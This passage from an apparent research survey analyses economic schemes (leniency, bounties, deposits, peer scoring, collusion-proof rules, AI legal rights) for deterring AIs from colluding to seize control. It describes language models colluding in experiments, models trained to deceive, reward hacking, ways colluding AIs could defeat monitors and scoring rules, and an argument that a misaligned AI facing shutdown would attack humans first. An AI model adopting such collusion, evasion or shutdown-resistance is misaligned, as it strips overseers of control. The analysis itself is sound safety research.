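40(1 − r) − rF

to A. Suppose also that humans pay w to any AI that informs and waive its penalty, even if both inform.

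If A trusts B completely, r is 0 and silence is worth 40 to A, however large the penalty. If r is 0.5 and the penalty F is 20, silence is worth only 10, so a reward of 11 is enough to make A inform. A small reward is therefore more likely to work if the AIs expect betrayal.

With a reward of 15 and a penalty of 20, mutual silence and mutual informing are both Nash equilibria, as they were without the penalty. If each AI expects the other to stay silent, it gets 40 by staying silent and 15 by informing, so both stay silent. If each expects the other to inform, it loses 20 by staying silent and gains 15 by informing, so both inform.

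A switches from silence to informing when r exceeds (40 − w)/(40 + F). The table shows this critical level of suspicion.

| Reward for informing | No penalty | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Above 40 | A always informs | A always informs | A always informs |

With a heavy penalty, even slight doubts will make A inform, but if an AI has no doubts, only a reward above 40 will work. When both outcomes are possible, Spagnolo compares how risky each one is for the players, an idea from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In this game, informing is less risky if the critical level is below 0.5. With a reward of 15 and a penalty of 20, the critical level is 0.42, so a player with no idea what its partner will do should inform, even though both would do better if they stayed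 silent.

A penalty also makes large plots more fragile. In the earlier example, a seizure needed twenty AIs, each 95% likely to stick to the plan, and joining was worth about 1.5 units. If any AI that abandons the plan also informs, and each of the others then loses 20 units, staying silent is worth about −11 units, so immunity alone would be enough to make an AI inform.

The offer can only work if the AIs know about it and can accept it. Spagnolo stresses that a programme has to be public and predictable, since a firm that has never heard of it has no reason to fear that its partners will use it to report them all. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no such offer, and none of them told a human.

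### How leniency can help a cartel

Leniency also lowers the fines that colluding firms can expect to pay. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) studies a programme that cuts the fine of every firm that cooperates with the authority, even after an investigation has begun. Cartel members can then agree either never to confess, or to all confess whenever the authority investigates and start colluding again afterwards.

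Suppose each firm earns 10 per period in the cartel and nothing under competition. A firm that undercuts the cartel earns 15 once, and the discount factor is 0.8. The full fine is 40, and the authority convicts 90% of the silent cartels it investigates. Without leniency, by Motta and Polo's formulas, no cartel forms if the chance of being investigated in each round is above 35%. If the authority forgives every firm that confesses, a cartel whose members plan to confess can survive until that chance reaches 70%.

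Motta and Polo still recommend leniency for authorities with limited budgets, because confessions shorten investigations and free staff for other cases. Under some conditions both plans are equilibria, and Motta and Polo assume the firms settle on the more profitable one. This assumption leaves out distrust, which largely determines the result of the calculation for A and B.

A modest reward for informing can help conspirators enforce their deals. Suppose A helps B hide some computing power, and B promises A a favour worth 10. Humans would take the favour back if they discovered the deal. With immunity and a reward of 5, A gains by reporting B if B breaks its promise, but not if B keeps it. The threat of being reported therefore makes B keep its promise. With a reward of 15, A gains by reporting B either way, so B has no reason to make the deal. Spagnolo's survey describes this danger in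 bribery and rigged auctions, and finds that rewards can remove it where reduced penalties make it worse.

### Whether leniency works on people

A rise in confessions doesn't prove that fewer cartels exist. Spagnolo points out that a perfect programme would leave no cartels to convict, and that convictions could rise because more firms were colluding.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can count every cartel. In one such experiment, reported in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) found that fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised their prices, because participants used the fines to punish each other. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When informers received rewards, prices fell to the competitive level.

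Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, traced the effect mainly to distrust. When the first informer received immunity, high fines strongly deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of discovering them itself. This fits the formula for A and B, in which the penalty matters only if A thinks B might inform. But the evidence is about people, and AIs that had learned to cooperate with one another might start with much less distrust.

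Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005) argue in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* that paying individuals, including a firm's employees, can deter collusion better than reducing fines. A colluding firm then has to stop everyone who knows about the cartel from reporting it. An AI that delegated parts of a plot to other agents would have the same problem, unless those agents shared its goals.

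### Translating human measures to AI

Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five categories and propose a version of each for AI systems. The table lists the main obstacles they name.

| Human measure | Version for AI systems | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower an agent's training reward, remove its tools or memory, or exclude it | Tracing collusion to one agent; agents that return in slightly altered form; discouraging useful cooperation |
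| Leniency and whistleblowing | Give immunity to the first agent that reports; pay agents to watch others | False or unverifiable reports; retaliation; agents that take turns to report, erase their history or collude without recognising it |
| Monitoring and auditing | Record messages, actions and memory; use overseer agents and random audits | Similar training that looks like coordination; hidden messages; agents that learn to evade detection; cost |
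| Market design | Hide or delay information about rivals, change partners, mix different models | Less useful cooperation; signals through timing or the order of actions; no design that suits every task |
| Governance | Document models, separate oversight from operation, deploy in stages, keep a way to shut agents down | Too many interactions for human review; agents that adapt faster than rules; unclear responsibility; overseers that collude too |

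The measures can interfere with each other. For example, Drexler wants to limit communication between AIs, but Idowu and colleagues warn that such limits could also stop an agent from reporting a plot.

Idowu and colleagues propose these measures without testing them, though they cite some simulations. In one, by Chica and colleagues, pricing programs colluded less as the researchers raised a penalty for charging more than the market average. Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee to guarantee the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, if the others cut theirs to punish it. If the guarantee works, the sellers never start a price war, so nobody has to pay out on it. But it protects a seller that openly leaves a price cartel, and an AI that left a plot to seize power might need protection from much worse than a price cut.

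### Deposits and bounties for AI agents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested a reporting scheme on language models. Ten simulated agents chose jobs from a shared pool over 1,000 time steps and earned 100 for each job they finished. Groups of two to five colluded, either by deferring to one another so that others got fewer jobs, or by sending one member to block the others' way. The scheme works as follows:

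1. Every agent pays an honesty deposit before it starts work.
2. A colluder can report its group anonymously, but must do so before the plan causes damage and must put down a second deposit.
3. The system's manager watches whether the accused agents behave as the report predicted.
4. If they do, they lose their honesty deposits and the first valid informer receives the money. If they don't, the informer loses its second deposit.

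A member of a group of n agents, each with a deposit of D, can therefore earn (n − 1)D by informing.

With no honesty deposit, the Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models colluded every time. When Liu and colleagues minimized the randomness of the models' answers, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the highest randomness they tried, collusion fell near zero in all three models only with deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

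They also tested the scheme with parts removed. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when informers were no longer anonymous. At a deposit of 500, GPT's rate rose from 53% to 67% when informers were no longer rewarded. Without rewards, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000, so penalties alone were not a reliable deterrent.

The models stopped colluding at deposits far below what theory requires in the worst case. To guarantee betrayal even if two colluders took every job, Liu and colleagues' formula requires a deposit of half the profit from all the jobs, which could be as much as 50,000 here. Part of the difference may be because colluders couldn't take every job. The models may also have responded to an explicit warning about collusion without calculating whether colluding was still profitable. If so, a model that did that calculation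 might keep colluding.

The experiment provides less evidence about how often agents would choose to inform. Blocking by two colluders cut the share of jobs completed from 70.5% to 62.3%, and reporting restored it to 70.5%, but the researchers had included an informer in each of those runs.

Liu and colleagues also had two robot arms pick up two red blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other arm, and the car started an auction between them. With the scheme, the models controlling the robots avoided collusion, announced that they weren't colluding, and in some cases looked for others to report. These announcements are weak evidence of honesty, though, because a colluder would have the same reason to make them.

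### Contracts that make computers betray each other

Conspirators can respond to such a scheme with a contract of their own. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this contest in the case of a client who rents two cloud computing services to do the same calculation and compares their answers. The services can save the cost of the work by sending the same wrong answer. All the agreements are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold deposits and make payments automatically.

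Suppose the job pays 10 and costs 6 to do, and a trusted third party charges 25 to redo it and settle a dispute. Dong and colleagues describe three contracts:

- **The Prisoner's contract.** Each service pays the client a deposit of 35. If only one cheats, the honest service receives the cheat's deposit minus the third party's fee. Honest work earns each service 4 and successful collusion 10, but a service that betrays its partner earns 14, so both do the work.
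- **The Colluder's contract.** One service secretly offers the other a bribe of 3, and each puts down 50 that it loses if it breaks their pact. Betrayal now costs the bribed service 36, while colluding earns it 13 and the ringleader 7, so both collude.
- **The Traitor's contract.** The client offers to compensate and reward the first service that reports the pact. The bribed service sends the agreed wrong answer, which protects its 50, and secretly gives the client the right one. It earns 17 and the ringleader loses 38. A service that makes a false report loses the 25 fee.

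A service that foresees the Traitor's contract has no reason to propose a pact. Dong and colleagues prove that honest work is then the only equilibrium, provided that the services deal with each other only once, no money comes from outside and the third party can always establish the right answer. They ran the contracts on the Ethereum blockchain for less than a dollar each, but didn't test whether real companies would behave this way.

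### Rewards and penalties for more powerful AIs

Humans can't check a report of a planned seizure by redoing a calculation. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the manager waits to see whether the accused agents carry out their plan, but waiting could be disastrous if the plan is to take control of everything. If humans act earlier, they have to rely on evidence that an AI might have invented. Under their rule, an agent gains on average from falsely accusing one other agent if the manager would believe it more than half the time, and from falsely accusing four if the manager would believe it more than a fifth of the time. A misaligned AI might also make a false accusation just to get humans to shut down an honest AI.

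Conspirators could also agree to penalties that outweigh the reward. Suppose that A hands over K units that it loses if it informs, as in the Colluder's contract. Even if A is certain that B will stay silent, humans must now offer more than 40 + K. Humans gain nothing by paying more than 80, so no reward worth offering is large enough if K is 40 or more. Liu and colleagues propose keeping the informer anonymous so that the others can't tell whose money to take. They put the chance of identifying it at one in ten, because their system has ten agents. But usually only the conspirators know the plan, and in a plot of two, B would know that A informed if B didn't. Dong's traitor avoids the problem by appearing to keep its side of the bargain, but doing that during a seizure would be much more dangerous. Collusion-proof reward rules are designed to work even if the AIs can pay one another.

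It is also unclear how a fine would deter an AI that owns nothing. Humans could shut it down, retrain it or take away its tools, but how much it would lose depends on what it wants. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has little to lose, as does one that cares only about a goal its copies will keep pursuing. Paying AIs for ordinary good conduct would give them something that humans could take away. Lowering an agent's reward during training changes the agent rather than threatening it, and may teach it to hide collusion better.

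Copies that care about each other are harder still to divide. As before, let k be the value to A of a unit in B's hands compared with one in its own. If A informs on a silent partner, it gains w but also minds B's loss of F, so it informs only if

w > 40(1 + k) + kF.

If k is 1 and F is 20, the reward must exceed 100, which is everything humans have. Without a penalty for B it would only have to exceed 80, so with such copies humans would do better to spare both AIs than to spare only the first to report, as Spagnolo advises. Copies also make the bounty easier to exploit. An AI could have one copy start a plot and another report it, and would profit if it didn't mind losing the first copy. Humans would have to treat the copies as a single party and make sure that the group didn't profit overall.

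Finally, the AIs may stand to gain more than any reward humans could offer. In the running example, humans always have enough to reward one informer, because the AIs would seize only what humans already own. Suppose the seizure would also give the AIs 300 units of future resources that humans can't yet hand over. Each AI then expects 0.8 × 200 = 160 units, more than humans own. Suspicion among the AIs could still reduce the required reward to an amount humans can offer, since at r = 0.5 and F = 20 an AI expects only 70 units from staying silent. But if the AIs could verify each other's intentions, r would be close to 0, and humans couldn't offer a large enough reward.

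## Reward rules that set one AI against another

A bounty for informers has no effect until a plot exists and one of its members decides to reveal it. Developers could instead make each AI's ordinary reward depend on what other AIs report or do, so that the AIs check one another during their normal work.

Bergemann and colleagues study rules of this kind. They use "type" to mean whatever the human doesn't know about an AI, including its beliefs about the other AIs. The human first commits to a rule. The AIs then report their types, the human recommends an action to each, and the AIs act. Each AI then receives a reward that can depend on everyone's reports and actions. An AI could lie about its type, ignore the recommendation, or do both, so the human needs a rule under which it gains nothing by doing so.

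Bergemann and colleagues assume that the human can give rewards of any size without giving anything up. That is plausible if the reward is a score that steers an AI's training, but not if it comes out of the 100 units that humans own. It also matters whether the AI cares about the score.

### Peer scoring

Peer scoring, which is meant for questions whose answers humans can't check, rewards an AI's report according to how well it predicts the reports of other AIs. The paper's example is abstract, but two AI inspectors reviewing a design illustrate it well. The design is equally likely to be safe or flawed. If it is safe, neither inspector sees a flaw, and if it is flawed, exactly one of them, chosen at random, sees the flaw. An inspector's type is "high" if it saw no flaw and "low" if it saw one. The human wants to approve only safe designs, but both inspectors always prefer approval.

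What an inspector saw tells it something about its colleague. A low type knows that the other is high. A high type thinks that the other is high with probability 2/3 and low with probability 1/3. Each report therefore implies a forecast of the other report, and the human can score the forecast with the quadratic rule

score = 2 × (probability the forecast gave to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared probabilities in the forecast).

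A report of "high" implies the forecast (2/3, 1/3), whose squares add up to 5/9. If the other inspector also reports "high", the score is 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9. The table gives all four scores.

| A's report | Score if B reports "high" | Score if B reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Low" | 1 | −1 |

Suppose B is honest. If A is a high type, its expected reward is 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for telling the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for lying. If A is a low type, it gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. In both cases A earns 2/9 more by telling the truth, even though the human never learns whether the design was safe. The full rule also subtracts whatever an inspector gains from approval and imposes an infinite penalty for disobeying the recommendation. The human then approves all the safe designs and no unsafe ones.

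If different types always hold different beliefs about the other AIs, a large enough score can get the AIs to do anything they are able to do. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a similar result for auctions in 1988.

But the proof considers only an AI that cheats alone. Bergemann and colleagues don't work out what inspectors in a pact would score, but we can calculate it from the same table. If both inspectors always report "high", each scores 7/9 per design. Honest inspectors are high types three-quarters of the time, so they average 3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 1 = 2/3. The pact therefore raises each inspector's average score by 1/9 per design, and the human approves every design, including the flawed ones.

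The pact is not self-enforcing. If B always reports "high", A gets 1 by reporting "low" and only 7/9 by reporting "high" as agreed, whatever A saw. To keep the pact, the inspectors would need some way to bind themselves, such as reading each other's code. Peer scoring therefore stops an inspector from lying alone, but it doesn't stop two inspectors who can bind themselves to lie together.

The AIs can sustain one dishonest arrangement without a binding agreement. If A always reports "low" and B always reports "high", the human rejects every design, A gets 1, and B gets 1/9. Neither gains by changing its report alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. However, their combined total is 10/9, less than the 4/3 they would get if both were honest.

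An occasional outside check would help against the bound pair. Suppose the human learns the truth about one design in twenty and fines both inspectors if they let a flaw through. The pact gains the pair 4/9 per flawed design, or 2/9 each on average, so a fine above about 4.4 each, on the same scale as the scores, would cancel the gain.

### Coupled rewards

Unlike peer scoring, which compares what AIs report, Bergemann and colleagues' second scheme compares what they do. Two AIs, A and B, each choose a number, and the human wants both to choose the correct value θ, which only the AIs know. A wants θ + 1 and B wants θ − 2, so their biases are 1 and −2. The human's loss is the sum of the two squared errors. If each AI chooses the number it wants, the loss is 1 + 4 = 5.

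The human doesn't know the biases but does know how they are related. Here B's bias is always −2 times A's, which the paper would write as the curve f(b) = −2b. For this curve, the paper's reward formula reduces to a fine on each AI that grows with D, the difference between their choices:

A pays (1/(3η) − 1/2) × D²,

B pays (2/(3η) − 1/2) × D².

The human picks η, a small positive number. At η = 0.1, the penalty is 2.83D² for A and 6.17D² for B. In the only Nash equilibrium, A chooses θ + 0.15 and B chooses θ − 0.15, and the human's loss falls from 5 to 0.045. A smaller η brings both choices closer to θ.

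Equal fines for disagreement would not be enough, because each AI would give up the same amount and they would meet around θ − 0.5, halfway between what they want. A heavier fine on B makes B concede more, and the human can use the curve to work out how much heavier it has to be. The same fines would work if the biases were 2 and −4. They would help even if the human had the curve slightly wrong. If B's bias were really −1, for example, the loss would fall from 2 to about 0.24. But Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the fines when biases follow no known curve.

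A pact undoes the careful division of the fines. If A and B maximise their summed payoff and settle up privately, it no longer matters which of them pays. Together they pay 9D², so they want to stay close to each other, but nothing draws them towards θ. Their best joint plan is to choose about θ − 0.42 and θ − 0.58. The human's loss is then about 0.51, more than eleven times the loss without a pact, and lowering η further leaves it at about 0.5. (This calculation, too, goes beyond the paper, which considers only AIs that choose separately.)

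A would not join without payment, because its payoff falls from −0.98 to −2.09 under the joint plan, while B's rises from −3.98 to −2.17. B would have to pay A at least 1.11, and could pay up to 1.80 without ending up worse off. The pact therefore requires both a way for B to pay A and a way to bind them to the agreement. Developers might be able to block one of these even if they can't block the other.

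How much the pact hurts the human depends on how lopsided the AIs' biases are. If A wants θ + 1 and B wants θ − 1, AIs bound by the pact settle almost exactly on θ. The human's loss is then about 0.006, compared with 0.02 when the AIs compete, so the human would prefer that they collude.

### A weaker AI that oversees a stronger one

Developers already use weaker, more trusted models to supervise stronger ones. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, a strong AI again knows the correct value θ, which lies between 0 and 1. A weak monitor doesn't know θ but can detect the strong AI's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor also has a bias. The table applies the paper's formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

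| What the monitor can do | Human's loss if the strong AI has no bias | Human's loss if its bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the strong AI or impose a default of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range of permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the strong AI's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power can correct the strong AI more precisely, but it corrects towards its own goals. If the strong AI is probably unbiased, the human does best by giving the monitor only a yes-or-no decision.

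Bergemann and colleagues then show how to remove the monitor's influence. The human writes a menu of reward schedules, one to cancel each bias the strong AI might have, and the monitor picks one. Each schedule also permits two extreme actions, with rewards set so that the strong AI takes one only if the monitor has picked the schedule for a different bias. A monitor that picks the wrong schedule to pull the result its own way will therefore sometimes get a result far from anything it wants. Under this scheme the strong AI chooses θ, and the human needs to know only how large the monitor's bias could be.

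The threat works because the strong AI can't keep itself from taking the extreme action. If it could promise the monitor not to take that action, the monitor could understate its bias by 0.1 and get the result it wants. Under the paper's payoff formulas, the strong AI would also gain, so the two could make this deal without any payment.

### Rules built to withstand collusion

Economists have long known that a rule can work against individuals acting alone but fail when they collude. Jean Tirole studied collusion inside organisations in 1986. In *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, Martimort and Laffont (1997) point out that the usual theory of groups assumes either that agents can't enforce agreements with each other or that the designer can prevent such agreements at no cost. We can't safely assume either about advanced AIs.

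In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), the same two economists, Laffont and Martimort, study how much the designer loses when agents collude. They consider a government that wants to build a public good, such as a park, for two citizens. Each citizen places either a high or a low value on it, and the government must rely on what they report. If their valuations are correlated and they act separately, the government can get the ideal result by making each citizen's tax depend on the other's report, much as in peer scoring. Laffont and Martimort then add an organiser who collects the citizens' information, tells them what to report, and arranges payments between them.

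How much harm this collusion does depends on how closely the citizens' valuations are correlated. It does none if the valuations are independent. If the correlation is weak, the government has to build less than the ideal amount unless both citizens report a high valuation, and it has to leave some of the benefit to citizens who value the park highly. If the correlation is almost perfect, the government can come close to the ideal by building nothing whenever the reports differ. Honest reports seldom differ, so this rule does little harm, and it makes it hard for the citizens to organise a joint plan.

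The last result holds only if the colluders can't prove to each other what they know. Laffont and Martimort find that if they can, collusion becomes much harder to prevent when their information is almost perfectly correlated, and the government's best rule makes little use of their reports. Two copies of one model may have almost identical information. If they can also inspect each other, humans gain little from asking both.

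*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) offers a more hopeful result. It shows that a designer can often prevent collusion from reducing the designer's payoff, using a method Che and Kim call "selling the firm" to the group. The designer takes a fixed amount and leaves the agents the rest, so the agents can't gain at the designer's expense.

Che and Kim illustrate this with a buyer and two suppliers, whose costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In an ordinary auction, the supplier with the lower bid does the job and is paid the amount of the higher bid. Honest suppliers bid their costs, and the buyer pays 2/3 on average. But if the suppliers agree that one of them will bid 1, the buyer pays 1.

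Under the alternative, the buyer always pays 2/3 to the supplier with the *higher* bid, which must then pay the lower bidder its bid to do the work. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3, so suppliers with costs of 0.3 and 0.6 bid 0.6 and 0.7. The cheaper supplier receives 0.6 and earns 0.3 after its costs, while the other keeps about 0.07. Together they earn 2/3 minus the cost of the work. No pact can raise that total, because the payment is fixed and the cheaper supplier is already doing the work.

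Che and Kim's method can work even when the designer wants a result that differs from what is best for the group, because the group's members also keep secrets from one another. To carry out a different plan, they would have to pay each other to be honest, and the designer's fixed share leaves them too little money to do so. When their information is correlated, the method fails for two agents but generally works for three or more. Adding a third AI could therefore make the method work, provided that the AIs have secrets from each other.

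The same idea can fix the peer scores for the two inspectors. The human adds 4/9 to each inspector's score whenever the *other* one reports "low". Neither can affect its own bonus, so each still does best by reporting honestly if the other does. The pair's total is now 14/9 whether both report "high" or only one does, so the pact to approve everything no longer raises their total. This works with only two agents because two "low" reports can't both be true, so the human can safely punish them.

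Even this leaves the pair indifferent between honesty and lying, because their total reward is the same either way. Any outside benefit from approving a flawed design, however small, would make them prefer the pact. Changing the scores can't fix this, because the pair's reward depends only on their reports, not on what the inspectors saw. A rule that checks AIs only against each other can't give a united group a reason to tell the truth, unless the group's own preferences depend on what the truth is.

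A fixed payment also gives agents a reason to stay away. If the two suppliers' costs are 0.9 and 0.95, they lose a combined 0.23 under Che and Kim's scheme and would rather not take part. The 2006 paper assumes that agents form a pact only after they have agreed to participate. In *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009), bidders can also collude over whether to take part, and the designer can still exploit what the bidders don't know about one another. For AIs, the equivalent would be jointly refusing to work or jointly trying to escape the rules. Seizing the 100 units is an attempt to escape the rules, and dividing rewards within the rules protects humans only if the AIs prefer that division to what they could take outside the rules.

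Human designers may not know which AIs are able to collude. Che and Kim's method can handle this in many cases if the designers can identify two of the colluders. Guo and Yannelis (2020), in *Robust Coalitional Implementation*, find that only rules meeting stringent conditions work regardless of which groups form and what the agents believe. Designers who know which groups can form may even be able to benefit from collusion. Developers therefore have a practical reason to find out which of their systems can communicate or inspect one another.

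### Contests with a fixed total

The simplest way to keep a pair's total reward constant is to make one AI's gain the other's loss. Debate between two AIs does this if the judge can name only one winner. The hope is that a debater who lies will lose, because its opponent can win by exposing the lie.

Rubi Hudson has proposed a similar contest for AIs that make predictions. A single predictor has a reason to mislead whoever acts on its forecasts. Suppose a human can build project X, which has a 0.6 probability of success, or project Y, which has a 0.1 probability. The human asks an AI for both probabilities, builds the more promising project and uses the quadratic score to reward the AI's accuracy on that project. An honest forecast earns 0.52 on average if the human builds X and 0.82 if the human builds Y, because Y's failure is easier to predict. The AI therefore does best to claim that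 X is hopeless, since the human will then build Y and nobody will test the claim about X.

Now suppose two predictors each receive their own score minus the other's. Making the human choose Y no longer helps, since both would predict Y's failure equally well. If A still claims that X has no chance while B honestly says 0.6, a human who goes by the more hopeful forecast builds X. A then scores −0.2 on average and B scores 0.52, which leaves A 0.72 behind. Exaggerating Y's prospects wouldn't help either, because A would have to put Y's chance of success above 0.6 to get it built, and would then end up more than 0.5 behind.

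The two rewards always add up to zero, so no pact can increase their total. But the AIs may want something besides the reward. If both want the human to build Y, perhaps because it contains a flaw that would let them seize the 100 units, they can both claim that X is hopeless. Each then receives zero, as if both had been honest. B could gain 0.72 by betraying A, so the pact still needs either a binding promise or a prize worth more than 0.72 to each of them. Christiano's warning that the players' goals in debate are only nearly opposed applies here too.

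Some evidence suggests that criticism from a second model improves training. Bergemann and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2026) had one model criticise another's work before a third model decided the reward. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The result doesn't show how a critic would behave if the model it criticised could offer it something.

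### Peer scoring in language models

Bergemann and colleagues' peer scoring assumes that the human knows what each type of AI believes about the others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace that knowledge with a small language model, which they call the expert. To score A's answer to a question, the expert estimates how likely B's answer is, first without seeing A's answer and then after seeing it. A's score is

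log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

An informative answer helps the expert predict what others will say. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under shared background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. With enough participants and experts, a similar result holds approximately even if their background beliefs differ. Neither theorem covers binding pacts. Such a pact can give participants higher rewards than honesty without being an equilibrium, as the two inspectors' pact does.

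Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, without telling it which answers were correct. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

Weak experts also did surprisingly well at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scoring still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone must rely on the informant's testimony, so a misleading informant harms the juror's predictions more and loses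 more points. The method is less dependable outside technical subjects. Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of liars among four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored worse than the honest copies, but when two or more lied, the liars scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored better when two lied, and results were mixed when three did. Even then, a participant generally did better by being honest if the others' answers stayed the same.

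The deceptive models were instructed separately and had no chance to coordinate. Models that agreed on one false answer could make their answers much better predictors of each other, so the experiment probably understates what collusion could achieve. It also used small models from 2024. Qiu and colleagues consider guaranteeing against collusion an unsolved problem.

### An AI that solves and an AI that audits

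In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) run a different test, training one model to solve problems and another to audit the answers. They start from the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which offenders weigh what they would gain against the risk and severity of punishment. The auditor needs incentives too, because auditing uses resources and false alarms are worse.

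The two sets of incentives interact in an unexpected way. In the equilibrium of their basic model, the solver behaves well with probability

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm),

and the auditor audits with probability

(solver's gain from misbehaving) / (difference between the solver's reward and its punishment).

Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for a catch, and loses 1 for each audit and 5 more for a false alarm. In equilibrium, the solver then behaves well 60% of the time. If the solver gains 2 points by misbehaving and loses 10 if caught, the auditor checks 20% of its answers. Doubling the solver's punishment to 20 halves the rate of auditing, because fewer checks are needed to deter it, but the solver behaves no better. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch raises good behaviour to 76%.

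However, that larger reward could let the solver and auditor profit by colluding. If the punishment is still 10, the solver can make a mistake on purpose and let the auditor catch it. The solver loses 10, the auditor gains 20 − 1 = 19, and the pair is 9 better off before counting the solver's gain from misbehaving. Developers can prevent this by making the punishment at least 21, which cancels the auditor's gain of 19 and the solver's gain of 2. For the same reason, Spagnolo would pay informers only out of their partners' fines. The pair would still gain 2 each time the solver misbehaves and the auditor deliberately doesn't report it.

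The basic model has no stable equilibrium for training to settle into, so Agarwal and colleagues had a controller change the rewards during training. Their solver, a 7-billion-parameter model, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor could write one test that it expected the program to fail. After each round of training, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to good results.

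With changing rewards, the share of all answers that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on problems that the researchers kept out of training. With fixed rewards it ended at about 60%, and training the solver without an auditor left it at 62%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share was 56.8% with changing rewards and 84% with one of the fixed sets of rewards.

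Much of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It was more reliable on the LiveCodeBench problems it attempted, but it attempted far fewer and solved fewer overall than the solver with fixed rewards. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

They note that solvers and auditors may collude but didn't test whether theirs would. The auditor had to read the solver's code to do its job, and the staple-loving designer in Yudkowsky's example bribes its inspector through that same channel. In this experiment, humans could run the programs to find out who was right, but they couldn't do the same for a design that they can't understand or safely try.

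## Paying AIs to stay within human institutions

Several writers want to make AIs less inclined to break human rules by improving their position in human society. They would pay an AI for ordinary work or loyalty so that it has less reason to look for partners in a plot, whereas a bounty pays it to betray partners it already has.

### Why both sides attack under present law

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this traps humans and capable misaligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer will want to shut down or retrain an AI that doesn't share its goals, and courts and police will back the developer. The AI would then achieve nothing it wants, so it has a reason to disable humans first. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects an outcome as bad as any punishment.

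The table shows their payoffs, with the AI's first. "Attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

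Salib and Goldstein doubt that a law against shutting AIs down without good reason would work. Humans could still make the AI work for them full-time, so the law would only move some value from humans to the AI. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, giving the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500 satisfies both. If a one-sided attack brought in only 3,999, no split would satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law later, since everything the AI gained from it would come from them.

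### Trade as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. Without courts, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer can keep the money and the seller can keep the goods. Each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets 2 instead of 5, so both sides do better to keep the bargain.

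Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. But courts could enforce ordinary sales, such as a vaccine in return for computing power. Each sale gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 sales each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

This total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of sales needed, but that holds only if both sides are patient. With a discount factor of δ per sale, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, no number of sales is enough, because even endless trade is worth only 3,000. Frequent trade makes the condition easier to meet, since a party that trades every day needs to value next year's gains at only about 80% of this year's.

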